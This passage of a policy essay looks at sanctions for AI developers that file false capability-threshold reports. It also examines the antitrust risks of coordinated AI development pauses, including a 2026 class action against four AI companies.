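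Other sanctions can help without requiring impossibly large fines. A regulator could require a senior executive to sign each threshold report and make that person criminally liable for knowingly lying in it. The executive may care more about prison than about a fine that shareholders pay. In the Suboxone case, Indivior's former chief executive received a six-month sentence in connection with false data the company had sent to Massachusetts. A regulator could also bar a developer that has lied from triggering another freeze until an independent body confirms its evidence.

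The regulator could also take away the advantage, as the Unocal settlement did with the patents. Suppose it exposes a false report after one month, lifts the freeze, and takes the leader's new model off sale for ten months. The leader would lose $2bn a month for the four months before the rival arrives, then $1bn a month for the remaining six if its customers leave for the rival. The total, $14bn, is the same as the deterrent fine. But customers would lose access to a model that might be safe, and the rival would have the market to itself for six months.

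Penalties for failing to report a danger would have to be about as severe as penalties for a misleading report. If a developer risked billions of dollars by reporting a doubtful danger and $1m by concealing a real one, lawyers would usually advise it not to report.

### When developers agree to pause

Antitrust law treats a legal requirement that every developer stop after a threshold report very differently from an agreement among the developers to stop. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including most agreements to limit output.

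Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into the second group, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Safety might not be an adequate defence. In a 1978 case, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

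He applies this to the versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk because each developer decides for itself, while a formal pausing agreement carries the most. The mutual auditor falls in between, since each developer would have a separate contract with the auditor, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. The promises, notices and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

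A developer that lied to such an auditor might have less legal protection than one that lied to a legislature. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a private standards association with people who would vote against plastic conduit, which the steel companies said was a fire hazard. State and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the campaign was not protected petitioning, because the association was a private body whose members had a financial stake in the result.

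A class action filed on 18 September 2026 will test some of these questions. Four subscribers to AI services are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of other paying users. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development and leaders of the other three publicly supported it. A coordinated slowdown would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable.

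The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to compete less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That is the right legal distinction, but public support for an essay is fairly weak evidence of a commitment to slow down. The complaint also cites the July letter from AI company employees. Because the letter asked the government to act, antitrust law probably protects the letter itself, though a court may still consider it as evidence of what the companies intended.

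SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that a federal judge had refused to separate it. The ruling did not decide whether the four companies had agreed to anything.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Two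 former antitrust officials saw no need for an exemption, while the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

The existing antitrust exceptions do not clearly cover a pause. Government guidance from 2014 supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. A separate law treats joint research more leniently but excludes agreements to restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes changing that law to allow restrictions tied to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement in advance.

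Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined capability threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But if one developer's report could automatically stop all the others, the law would also give a leading developer a reason to exaggerate.
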